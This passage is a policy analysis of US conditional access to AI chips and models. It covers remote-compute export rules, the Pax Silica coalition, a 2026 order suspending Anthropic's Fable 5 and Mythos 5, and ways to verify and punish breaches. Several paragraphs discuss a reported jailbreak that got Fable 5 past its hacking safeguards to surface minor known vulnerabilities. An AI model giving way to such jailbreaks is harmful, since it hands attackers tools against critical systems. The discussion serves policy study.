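The second part of the rule covers data centres everywhere. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will rent more than roughly 750 H100s' worth of computing power to companies based in China, another embargoed country or Macau, or to their foreign subsidiaries. Chinese companies had been renting chips abroad that they could not legally import. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*).

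The rule also applies after delivery. If a data centre in Norway already has the chips and later takes on a large Chinese customer, the operator must get permission from BIS. Data centres that were serving such customers before the rule have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters are supposed to check how a data centre investigates who owns its customers, and a refusal to provide enough information counts as a warning sign. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or posts, which an operator can use for a Chinese retailer or social media company.

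The rule gives BIS a legal claim over how the owner of exported chips uses them, but no way to switch them off. BIS's main threat against an uncooperative data centre is to refuse future exports. That should work on a company that wants to expand, but much less well on one that already has the chips it needs.

In 2025, the Carnegie Endowment predicted that country-specific controls would push smuggling elsewhere and force Washington to keep adding countries, perhaps including some in Latin America. Brazil's place on the list is consistent with that prediction. The rule is too recent to have a track record.

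### Pax Silica

The State Department has built a coalition around the AI supply chain. It launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea, all of which signed a non-binding declaration, according to infoLibre's *La Unión Europea se une a la Pax Silica*. India, Qatar and the UAE also participate. The European Union, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands signed in June 2026, and XYZ's *UE podpisała deklarację w sprawie przystąpienia do amerykańskiej inicjatywy Pax Silica* reported that the total was expected to reach 24 that week.

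Pax Silica resembles the coalition O'Keefe proposed in Chips for Peace in that many of its members make chips, chipmaking equipment or the materials that go into them, but they have promised much less. At a summit in Washington in June 2026, 35 signatories, including states and industry representatives, agreed to promote innovation-friendly regulation, cooperate more closely and mobilise private companies. ABC Color's *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece* (2026) noted that the alliance had so far rested on declarations of principle.

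The United States went a little further on 15 November, when it signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE and the United Kingdom. In the text, reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), the signatories agree on what they mean by sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure, and affirm that protecting both is a shared task. They also resolve to create working groups. The five proposed would cover regulation that favours innovation, AI adoption, supply chains, secure trade hubs, and security. The American under secretary of state Jacob Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week, according to A News.

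The declaration mentions "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies" but does not commit anyone to supplying chips or models. It contains no obligation to test frontier models, no provision for inspections and no procedure for expelling a member. A government could sign it without changing any law, but would have no written commitment to cite to Washington if a shipment failed to arrive.

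Membership may help a country in private negotiations, but it did not protect Singapore or the European Union from general restrictions. Singapore, a founding member, signed the declaration on 15 November, and the next day BIS named it as one of the five countries with a high risk of diversion. The European Union's representative signed on 23 June, while an American order was still preventing every European citizen from using Anthropic's two newest models.

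Supporters would reply that Pax Silica was never meant to ration access. Helberg wants it to offer an American alternative to the UN's Global Digital Compact, whose emphasis on digital sovereignty he thinks can lead countries to pay for inefficient duplicates. An Israeli official, Erez Askal, speaks of "Collaborative Sovereignty" in Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies*. infoLibre considers the EU's accession a form of vassalage. It quotes the political scientist Benjamin Bürbaumer, who thinks the United States wants to secure the whole AI value chain, from raw materials to paying customers. Both sides can cite the texts, which commit members to reducing excessive dependence but let the United States set the terms on which it supplies its partners.

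### The order of 12 June 2026

The order that shut Europeans out concerned two versions of the same model, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. Fable 5 was available to the public and had safeguards to stop people using it for hacking. Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme for defending computer systems.

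Project Glasswing was already a form of conditional access, in which a company chose the members and the purpose. Fortune (2026) reported that about 200 firms had Mythos through the programme in early June, among them Apple, Google and Microsoft. Computer Weekly gave a figure of about 50 organisations for Mythos 5. Fortune's count may be higher because it includes firms that had used an earlier version. Health, power, water and communications organisations in more than 15 countries had been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in their own systems.

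On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign national use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if it did not comply, according to the Reuters report in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening. Its older models stayed available.

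Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story in News Times, reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions. Both accounts can be true if the letter named a danger without giving evidence for it. Officials separately told Anthropic that they knew of a way to jailbreak Fable 5 (get it to ignore its safeguards). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that, according to the administration, Amazon had raised the problem and Anthropic had failed to respond seriously.

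This would have been a serious problem if officials were right about the jailbreak. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same underlying abilities, so anyone who could remove Fable's safeguards would have something close to Mythos, and the careful selection of Glasswing members would no longer protect anyone. The government also had a reason to act quickly, since nobody could undo a successful attack on a power company, while Anthropic could restore an account in an afternoon.

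Anthropic disputed both the facts and the standard. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it had received only verbal evidence. As it understood the technique, a user asked Fable to read some software and fix the flaws. This had exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. Before the release, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several outside groups had helped test Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours, and none had found a universal jailbreak, one that removes the safeguards across a wide range of tasks.

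The company admitted that somebody would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, because it did not believe any developer could yet prevent them all. It aimed to make jailbreaks narrow or hard to develop, and to watch for people using them. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough reason to withdraw a model, no frontier developer could release a new one. It supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

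Some independent people in the field agreed, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. The claim that the exposed flaws were minor still comes only from Anthropic, and a weak demonstration does not rule out a stronger one. A better objection to the order may be that restricting access by nationality did not address the danger. A jailbreak works equally well for an American user, so the order would have left the method available to Americans. It removed that risk only because Anthropic could not apply it as written.

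### Did the government have the authority?

Lutnick relied on a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department control exports of emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

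Other experts doubted that the order was lawful. Export regulations apply when a company sends a machine or file abroad, but they did not cover hosted access. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) likewise concluded that the order stretched the law from transfers of technology to its use. No court settled the question before the government withdrew the order.

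Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a congressional committee in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, S&P Global (2026) reported. A review would have taken time, but reviewers might have noticed the mismatch between the jailbreak and the nationality rule.

Earlier in 2026 the Defense Department had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance and autonomous weapons. That dispute doesn't show that the June order was a reprisal, and the government had cooperated with Anthropic on testing Fable before its release. But because Lutnick had published no general test for dangerous models, outsiders could not check whether he would have treated another company the same way.

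### How Anthropic got its models back

Anthropic's engineers met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June and talked to them almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick granted a partial exception. In a letter quoted by Axios, he allowed organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 without a licence. He wrote that he could change the list "at any time".

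The list contained about 100 American companies and government agencies, according to Capacity's *Fable 5 return imminent as Trump administration softens stance* (2026). Anthropic described them as organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Foreign members of Project Glasswing were still waiting for access, even if they did the same work. A foreign engineer at a listed American company could now use the model, so access depended more on whether a person's employer was listed than on their nationality.

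Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Cybersecurity News (2026) reported that he mentioned in his second letter that Anthropic had undertaken to look for security risks and report them, work with the government on how it released current and future models, and disclose any malicious use of Fable or Mythos.

Anthropic published its own, somewhat more detailed list, which GovConWire summarised. The company would give government testers earlier access to new models, quickly report serious jailbreaks, provide staff and computing power for government security research, and help write common industry standards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* said that the company had begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners on a shared scale for rating how serious jailbreaks are.

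Through the order, the government gained an early look at future models and a say in how Anthropic releases them, and a severity scale could prevent another dispute over whether a particular jailbreak matters. It is less certain how much of this was new, since Anthropic had already given the government Fable to test before its release. After the first letter, Axios noted that it was unclear how Anthropic had dealt with the original concern. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the result as an uneasy truce.

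The episode was unusual as a form of conditional access because the people who lost access could do nothing to regain it. Better security at the hypothetical Danish hospital or a new Danish law would not have restored access to Fable, because access depended entirely on promises that one American company made to the US government.

### Trusted partners

The shutdown came just before the annual summit of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, in Evian, France. Representatives of several countries raised the problem with Lutnick at a dinner on 15 June and discussed giving "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. The Straits Times' *G-7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*, a Reuters report based on diplomatic sources, said the partners could be countries or companies. The aim was to let them build better defences against cyberattacks.

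It would have mattered a lot whether the partners were countries or companies. A country could have earned trust by tightening its export controls or security laws, and every hospital and bank in it might then have benefited, whereas a company could only have qualified for itself. The European Union also asked for Mythos because it wanted to study what a model so good at finding software flaws could mean for Europe, and experts were already worried about attacks on banks. It is harder for a regulator to regulate a model if it needs the supplier's permission to examine it.

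In the United States, access to new models became more selective. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview around the time Anthropic was restoring Mythos 5, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic says Mythos 5 gets approval for small set of select customers*. The government had been reviewing OpenAI's model too, and OpenAI said such reviews were not sustainable. An executive order had given federal agencies until August to set up a formal process for assessing AI models' hacking abilities.

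By September 2026 the White House had a "trusted partner" programme that let selected companies use the most advanced models before their public release. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reported that many companies wanted to join and that people outside the administration were confused about it. With early access, a company can repair its software before attackers get the same model. But unclear admission criteria give applicants no particular reason to improve their security, and they may do better by improving their relations with the White House.

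On 18 November, OpenAI announced that NATO was using its cybersecurity platform, Daybreak, to review software, investigate suspicious activity, and find and repair vulnerabilities, the Emirati news agency WAM (2026) reported. The deal gives allies the defensive tools that the G7 governments had asked for in June, without a general agreement on who counts as trusted. The US government could hardly use this access as leverage, because cutting NATO off would also expose American networks and soldiers.

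### Talks with China

The United States and China have discussed AI safety without making access to technology part of the deal. Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI safety, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported. They met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, three days after BIS released its new chip rule.

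The summit's results were general. Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to create some common safety mechanisms, which BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) described as "minimum guardrails". Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the two leaders had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The two sides would have to define what counts as a decision and what counts as taking part before either could check whether the other was complying.

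Xi called for closer coordination on AI risks and said that AI must stay under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump told the APEC meeting that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a bilateral understanding leaves both governments free to reject rules written by anyone else. The two largest suppliers may therefore agree on limits without giving other countries a say.

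China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the new chip rule, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* listed chips and export controls among the large disputes still open. The outcome resembles Amodei's September proposal to hold talks with China about shared limits while keeping the best chips from it. The talks continued after the chip rule, which is some evidence that the two policies can coexist, but neither side has yet had to make a commitment that would be hard to keep.

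### Rules or permissions?

An access scheme is a rule-based bargain if a government or company can find out in advance what it must do to get access, and can count on getting it once it has met those requirements. By this standard, American policy has become less rule-based since May 2025. The table applies both tests to the main measures.

| Measure | Could applicants know the test in advance? | Did passing it secure access? | Who decided? |
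|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule | Mostly, through published limits and security standards | Up to the limits, on paper; never enforced | BIS |
| UAE rule, July 2026 | Partly; BIS names factors but no threshold | Only for listed organisations | BIS, case by case |
| Licences for five countries, November 2026 | Partly; BIS names factors but no threshold | No | BIS, case by case |
| Pax Silica | It set no test for access | No | Each supplier state separately |
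| Mythos 5 list, 26 June 2026 | No | Only while Lutnick kept the name on the list | Commerce secretary |
| White House trusted partners | Not clearly | Unclear | White House |

The November 2026 rule is the hardest to classify because only part of it is precise. It sets a numerical threshold, so a data centre can calculate whether it needs a licence, but whether it will get one is mostly up to BIS.

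There are reasonable arguments for leaving officials this freedom. Opponents can use a published test to work out how to pass it, as when a smuggler sets up several companies that each order just under the limit. Officials may also learn about a danger that the rules don't cover, and the Diffusion Rule contained nothing that would have let them stop a jailbreak within hours. The Carnegie Endowment favoured published country groups, but still advised Washington not to specify exactly which reforms would move a country up, so that Washington could keep bargaining.

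However, a government will sacrifice less for access when the conditions are vague, because it might lose that access anyway. In the invented example used earlier, a country with an outside option worth 6 units had a surplus of 1 unit from membership. If access is worth 10 units a year, a single 19-day shutdown removes about half a unit, or half of that surplus. Fable's actual users lost less because Anthropic's older models kept working, but a government deciding whether to accept years of inspections would also have to consider longer shutdowns.

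The UAE has the most to lose if American policy changes. It spent years building an export-control system that satisfied Washington, and its new terms depend heavily on American companies running data centres there. On 20 November 2026 Trump said he would forbid American companies to build data centres abroad, and suggested that exporting advanced chips had been destructive because it helped other countries catch up. TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI* reported that he had not yet discussed the idea with his advisers. If he carried it out, the UAE could lose much of what it had gained, even if it had kept all its promises.

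## How could a breach be detected, judged and punished?

Training a frontier model leaves traces because it takes thousands of specialised chips, a building to hold them and a great deal of electricity, but misusing a finished model may leave almost no trace. The table lists seven ways to check whether members keep the rules, and the status of each in early December 2026.

| Method | Breach it could reveal | What it would miss | Status |
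|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production and sales records | Chips going to an undeclared buyer | Buyers behind front companies | Partly in use, through company records and US reporting rules |
| Data-centre inspections | Missing or undeclared chips at a known site | Sites that inspectors don't know about | US and company checks; no international inspectorate |
| Cloud providers' reports | Large rentals to forbidden customers | Customers who hide their owners; companies using their own chips | US rule in force since 19 November 2026 |
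| Chip location checks | Chips moved to a forbidden country | Who is using the chips | Nvidia's software in use; US law pending |
| Inspection of what chips have run | A forbidden training run | Work on unmonitored chips | Proposed, with research under way |
| Peer review | Weak laws or regulators | Secret projects | In use for finance; proposed for AI |
| National intelligence | Smuggling and secret facilities | Whatever agencies fail to find or won't share | In use by individual states |

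### Finding the chips

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the work into three tasks: stopping monitored data centres from breaking the rules, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding existing chips that are not monitored. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first.

New chips are easier to follow because few companies can make them. Only three firms produce high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and TSMC dominates the packaging that joins it to the processor. A draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, would have inspectors follow chips from these factories until they are assembled into servers. The inspectors could tell AI chips from phone chips partly by their larger memory.

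A factory's records show who placed an order, but the chips may end up with someone else. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports an allegation that the Chinese company Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. Under the US rule of November 2026, factories should check both where a chip's designer is located and where the designer's ultimate parent company is headquartered, according to National Law Review. A front company that conceals its parent might still pass these checks.

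Many chips left the factory before anyone kept such records. The research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further research could trace many of the rest, but would still leave about a million unaccounted for.

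Inspectors could also search satellite images, which reliably reveal data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. In one test, a program that did this found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones. Data centres that big need large cooling equipment, which looks odd on a fairly small building. A data centre with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

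These results assume that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out a concealed cluster of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s, although hiding the larger one would be difficult. They also warn that their 10,000-chip limit rests on a single public analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, and employees may report them. The US Senate has passed a bill that would give people who report chip smuggling 10 to 30 percent of the resulting fines, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

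At a known site, inspectors can count the chips. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* calls on-site inspections effective but labour-intensive. Independent auditors could share the work, but the US government has no system for accrediting them. Peer reviewers could discover problems that satellite images would not show, such as a country's AI regulator having no engineers, but they would depend on what that country's government let them see.

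### Where a chip is and who is using it

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software lets the company check remotely where chips are. The customer installs a program on its servers that sends Nvidia data about the chips. The time a signal takes to travel between a chip and Nvidia's servers gives a rough location, probably no more precise than a country, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's AI chips can reportedly be tracked*. On newer chips, a cryptographic check also confirms that the hardware is genuine.

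The software was optional at first, so a smuggler could decline to install it. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), Nvidia made it compulsory on 30 November 2026 for foreign "neoclouds", which specialise in renting out AI chips. The software covered more than 100,000 chips at the time, or about one in 200 of those Epoch counted. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reported that Nvidia has not disclosed what happens to a customer that refuses.

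Congress may require location checks by passing the proposed Chip Security Act. In March 2026, a trade association that includes Nvidia called the bill's requirements untested and possibly unworkable. But Bill Foster, a congressman who sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December to add the bill to the annual defence legislation, which Congress had not yet passed.

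A chip can stay in Malaysia while a company in Shanghai uses it over the internet. Cloud providers' reports on their customers are supposed to reveal such use. The November rule counts the capacity of linked data centres together, but a customer could rent from several unconnected providers and stay under the limit at each. Splitting a training run this way is slow because the chips have to exchange so much data, though Koopmanschap and Barten note that new training methods need less of this exchange.

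### Why training is easier to check than use

A rule on large training runs limits computation, which inspectors can measure. An H100 chip can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second, and perhaps 40 percent of that during training, so about 320 of them could perform 10^24 operations in 90 days. In their draft for MIRI, Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above that size. Other proposals set the limit at 10^25, which would take about 3,200 H100s over the same period, or at 10^27, which would take about 320,000.

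Satellites would probably reveal a project large enough to break the highest of these limits in 90 days. But a member could break the MIRI limit with chips that fit in four shipping containers, so the MIRI draft would also move chips into monitored data centres and track clusters as small as 16 H100s. A higher limit would be easier to enforce, but it would allow more dangerous models each year because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation.

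Inspectors at a monitored data centre would need to know whether the chips are running an existing model or training a new one. They could measure power use and network traffic, which differ between the two. They could also ask for copies of a model saved at different points in its training, rerun a short part of that training on their own machines and compare the results. These methods are still being researched, and O'Keefe cautions that nobody knows how well they would work against a well-funded, expert opponent.

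A rule on how members use a model is much harder to check. A hospital summarising patient records and a ministry compiling files on its critics may use the same model on the same chips. An inspector would have to read their requests to tell them apart, which would expose the patients' records. A technology industry group argued in Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* that even suggesting such checks would make foreign customers more worried about their privacy.

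The supplier of a hosted model can examine requests on its own computers, but nobody can do so once a member has a copy of the weights. A supplier worried about surveillance or weapons therefore has a reason to offer only hosted access, which also lets it close a member's account.

Inspectors can confirm that a developer ran a required safety test, but not that the model is safe. *International Agreements on AI Safety* points out that small changes to a test's wording can change the result, and that nobody can anticipate every dangerous ability. A model that can't answer difficult biology questions probably can't help someone build a biological weapon, but a model that answers them correctly may still be unable to help.

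Government programmes are the hardest to check because the government controls most of the evidence. It can keep inspectors out of a military site, close its airspace to surveillance aircraft, withhold electricity records and imprison employees who talk. Satellites can photograph a site without the government's permission, but they show only the outside of buildings. Inspectors could therefore know least about some of the most dangerous projects.

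### Who decides that a member has broken the rules?

Any method of detecting breaches will sometimes flag an innocent country. Suppose 100 countries belong to an agreement and five of them cheat in a given year. A check catches half of the cheats but also flags one in 20 compliant members. On average, it will flag two or three cheats and nearly five innocent countries, so about two-thirds of its flags will be wrong.

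If a second, independent check with the same error rates has to confirm each accusation, about five in six confirmed accusations will be correct, but the two checks will catch only a quarter of the cheats. In the earlier model of compliance, halving the chance of detection doubles the length of exclusion needed to deter cheating, from two years to four for a country whose outside option is worth 4.

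A scheme can reduce this problem by requiring less evidence for mild measures than for severe ones. One failed check might justify an inspection, while only a confirmed breach would justify expulsion. Under the Senate's whistleblower bill, a credible report would be enough to require an investigation within 60 days.

At present, the supplier usually decides alone whether a buyer has broken the conditions. In November 2025 the US government approved the sale of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each to the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, reported that the Bureau of Industry and Security was still discussing the requirements with the companies and would itself monitor compliance. A single office can act quickly, but it can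 also overlook a breach by a partner it values, or declare one to gain a concession on something else.

A vote of the members would carry more authority, but the voting rule matters. One ally can protect the accused if the decision has to be unanimous, while the supplier states and their allies may be able to expel anyone if a simple majority is enough. The agreement could also make penalties automatic unless members vote to stop them, as the "snapback" of sanctions on Iran did. This prevents an ally from blocking a penalty but makes a false accusation harder to stop.

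Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would start as the only members of the executive council that governs the agreement. Scher and colleagues want few decision-makers so that the council can respond quickly. But if one member accused the other of a breach, nobody on the council would be neutral. Both would keep their own means of checking, so in practice each might act on its own conclusion.

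An independent technical body would be more trustworthy in establishing facts, such as whether a training run exceeded the limit, but whether to expel a major economy would remain a political decision. The body would also have trouble using intelligence, because an agency may refuse to explain how it learned of a secret site. One solution is to let the agency's tip justify a challenge inspection, a visit that any member can demand on suspicion, and to base the finding only on what the inspectors see.

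Neither O'Keefe nor Koopmanschap and Barten settle these questions. In one possible arrangement, the technical body would establish the facts, and the supplier could suspend access for 30 days if the danger required immediate action. Any longer penalty would need a vote in which the accused took no part. Without that vote, access would resume automatically after the 30 days. A panel with no members from the supplier's or the accused's country would hear appeals.

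### Matching the penalty to the breach

The table shows how a scheme might move from a warning to expulsion, and how a member could return.

| Step | When it fits | What the supplier does | How the member recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | A late report or an unconfirmed suspicion | Sets a deadline; access continues | Correct the record |
| Reduced service | A confirmed minor breach | Delays chips and offers slower or older hosted models | Repair the fault; full service resumes automatically |
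| Suspension | A serious breach or a refusal to admit inspectors | Stops chips and payments; closes hosted accounts except for essential services | Admit inspectors; hosted access returns first |
| Expulsion | Repeated or deliberate serious breaches | Ends all supply and technical support | Apply again; chips resume after a trial period with hosted access |

Expulsion does the least damage to members that already hold chips and weights, because they can keep running their models. Nvidia's tracking software cannot disable a chip (Jacobs, *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*).

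Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would add a "kill switch" to chips. Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before connecting. If the supplier could refuse to renew the licence, it could stop a customer from using a chip almost as easily as it can close an account.

Customers have good reason to dislike kill switches in chips. An attacker who learned to operate the switch could shut down every hospital system that ran on them. In 2025 the Chinese government summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in its H20 chips, and the company's security chief replied that even a well-intended secret backdoor was a dangerous vulnerability. Manufacturers have resisted earlier proposals for kill switches over their cost, reliability and possible effect on foreign sales, according to the Atlantic Council's *How the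 Chip Security Act could usher in an era*.

Ending all access at once has several disadvantages, even when the supplier can do it. It leaves the supplier with nothing more to threaten and the member with no further reason to let inspectors in. If small and large breaches carry the same penalty, a government that has already committed a small one may as well commit a large one. A mistaken accusation does far more harm when it shuts down a country's public services than when it delays a shipment.

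But graded penalties give a cheater time to finish the project. By the calculation above, about 3,200 H100s could complete a run of 10^25 operations in the 90 days that the November rule gives some data centres to obtain a licence. A supplier should therefore immediately cut off whatever helps the suspected project, such as new chips and large cloud rentals, and be slower to cut off services that other people use.

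### Why a supplier may not carry out its threat

A member that doubts the threat has less reason to comply. Let q be the chance that the supplier actually excludes a member found to be cheating. The earlier condition for compliance then becomes:

p × q × T × S > G

The other terms are the chance of detection (p), the years of exclusion (T), the yearly surplus from membership (S) and the gain from cheating (G). For the country whose outside option is worth 4, exclusion has to last more than two years if the supplier is certain to act, and more than eight years if the country thinks there is only a one-in-four chance that the supplier will act.

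A mild penalty can therefore deter more than a harsh one if the supplier is more likely to impose it. Suppose this country would lose 3 units a year if fully excluded, but the supplier would carry out that threat only one time in five. The country would lose 1 unit a year if its service were reduced, and the supplier would carry out that threat nine times in ten. The expected loss is 0.6 units a year from the threat of exclusion and 0.9 from the threat of reduced service.

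Lost revenue is one reason not to punish a breach. Eastland reports that Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from selling less advanced chips to the Chinese region in the three months to October 2026, and that ASML expected about 20 percent of its annual revenue to come from China. Jim Banks, a Republican senator, said that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his earlier bill to give American buyers priority for AI chips. A government doesn't lose this revenue, so it may be readier to act than a company, but companies still lobby it.

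Alliances also matter. Congress softened the proposed Match Act, which would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. American officials would first have to negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands. Companies such as ASML would need permission to service restricted machines already in China, which an earlier version would have banned. Parts of the American government may also disagree. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale points to a split over the November rule, which BIS described as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

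A supplier may also hesitate to punish a breach because closing a country's accounts would affect patients who had no part in it. A member that expects this could run essential services and forbidden research on the same system to deter punishment. Separate accounts for essential services would weaken this tactic, provided the supplier could check what the accounts were used for.

The supplier must also consider whether a rival would replace it. If an expelled member buys from a rival instead, the supplier loses its influence over that member and its ability to inspect it. But letting a breach pass may encourage other members to cheat. The hardest case is therefore an occasional breach by a large customer, because punishing that customer is expensive and ignoring the breach weakens the threat of punishment for everyone else.

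### When the supplier breaks the bargain

A supplier can also break an agreement by cutting off a compliant member or by adding conditions once the member relies on the technology. Foreign users lost access to Anthropic's models in June 2026 although they had broken no rule. Such a breach leaves a member worse off than if it had never joined, because the member has already taken on the burden of complying and may have given up its own AI programme.

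The November 2026 rule imposed conditions on chips that data centres had already installed. WilmerHale notes that BIS had earlier advised that export rules did not cover providing computing power as a service, so some operators may have signed large Chinese customers without expecting to need a licence.

Companies can change the terms too. In November, Nvidia began requiring computing providers in Southeast Asia to join its tracking system to become official partners, who get preferred access to chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Within weeks, the software was compulsory for specialist AI cloud providers everywhere outside the United States. Providers that had bought their chips when tracking was optional had no say in the change.

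A safety agreement should still allow new conditions, because it has to change as developers learn to train dangerous models with fewer chips. It could require the supplier to publish its reasons for a new condition, apply it to every member and allow time to adapt. A member that refused the condition could leave without being treated as having broken the agreement.

A member has few ways to punish its supplier. It can stop buying, but it probably needs the service more than the supplier needs the money. It can stop complying or send inspectors home, as Iran did in stages after the United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement, but this makes everyone less safe. Members therefore have reason to ask for guarantees before they join.

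### What guarantees cost the supplier

A notice period gives a hospital time to move its records and find another model, but it also gives a country more time to cheat. If the country with an outside option of 4 keeps full access and goes on cheating for six months after inspectors catch it, the exclusion needed to deter it rises from two years to two and a half. The supplier will also want an exception for emergencies, and the notice period offers little protection if the supplier alone decides what counts as an emergency.

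A notice requirement in a commercial contract may not help when a government order takes effect within hours, as the June order did. A member worried about the American government needs a commitment from that government, preferably one that its courts would enforce.

Escrow means leaving something valuable with a neutral third party, which releases it when agreed conditions are met. A supplier could put money in escrow to compensate members it cuts off without an independent finding that they cheated. This would barely weaken legitimate punishment, because a member found to be cheating would get nothing. But a large supplier might accept losing the money.

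The supplier could instead deposit a copy of the model's weights, which would let the member keep its services running. The member would need its own chips to run the weights, and the copy would soon be out of date unless the supplier kept updating it. Releasing weights is also irreversible, so if the third party released them by mistake or a thief stole them, the supplier could not regain control of that model.

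Buying from several suppliers protects a member only if different governments control them. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are all subject to American orders, so a country that uses all three could lose them on the same day. But if a supplier elsewhere kept serving an expelled member, raising the value of that member's outside option from 4 to 6, exclusion would have to last more than six years to deter cheating. Suppliers could agree that if one of them cut off a member, the others would keep serving it unless an independent body found a breach, in which case all would stop. This would protect a compliant member from losing all access through one supplier's decision and prevent a cheat from switching suppliers. However, rival states would have to trust the same independent body and give up the chance to win one another's customers.

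Chips in the member's own territory offer the strongest protection against exclusion, since nobody can currently switch them off from abroad. If those chips preserved 2 of the 3 units of surplus that the country would otherwise lose, exclusion would again have to last more than six years. A supplier could limit this protection by allowing a member enough chips to run its hospitals and public services, but not enough to train a frontier model. The chips would also wear out or become outdated within a few years.

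The draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website presumes that members may buy chips from one another, but makes no such presumption for chipmaking equipment. This difference reflects a worry that a country could join, build a chip industry with other members' help and then withdraw, with factories that would keep supplying it with new chips.

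## Can those outside the agreement be kept without the technology?

A threat of exclusion is weak if the excluded country can get something nearly as good elsewhere. The best evidence on whether a supplier can prevent this comes from the American attempt to keep advanced AI chips from China, which began in October 2022. Chinese companies have since obtained restricted chips from smugglers, bought others under licence, rented more in foreign data centres and turned to Chinese manufacturers. China is hard to exclude because it has a huge market and its own chip industry. Most non-members would have neither, but they would also need far fewer chips and might try to buy them from China.

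### Smuggled chips

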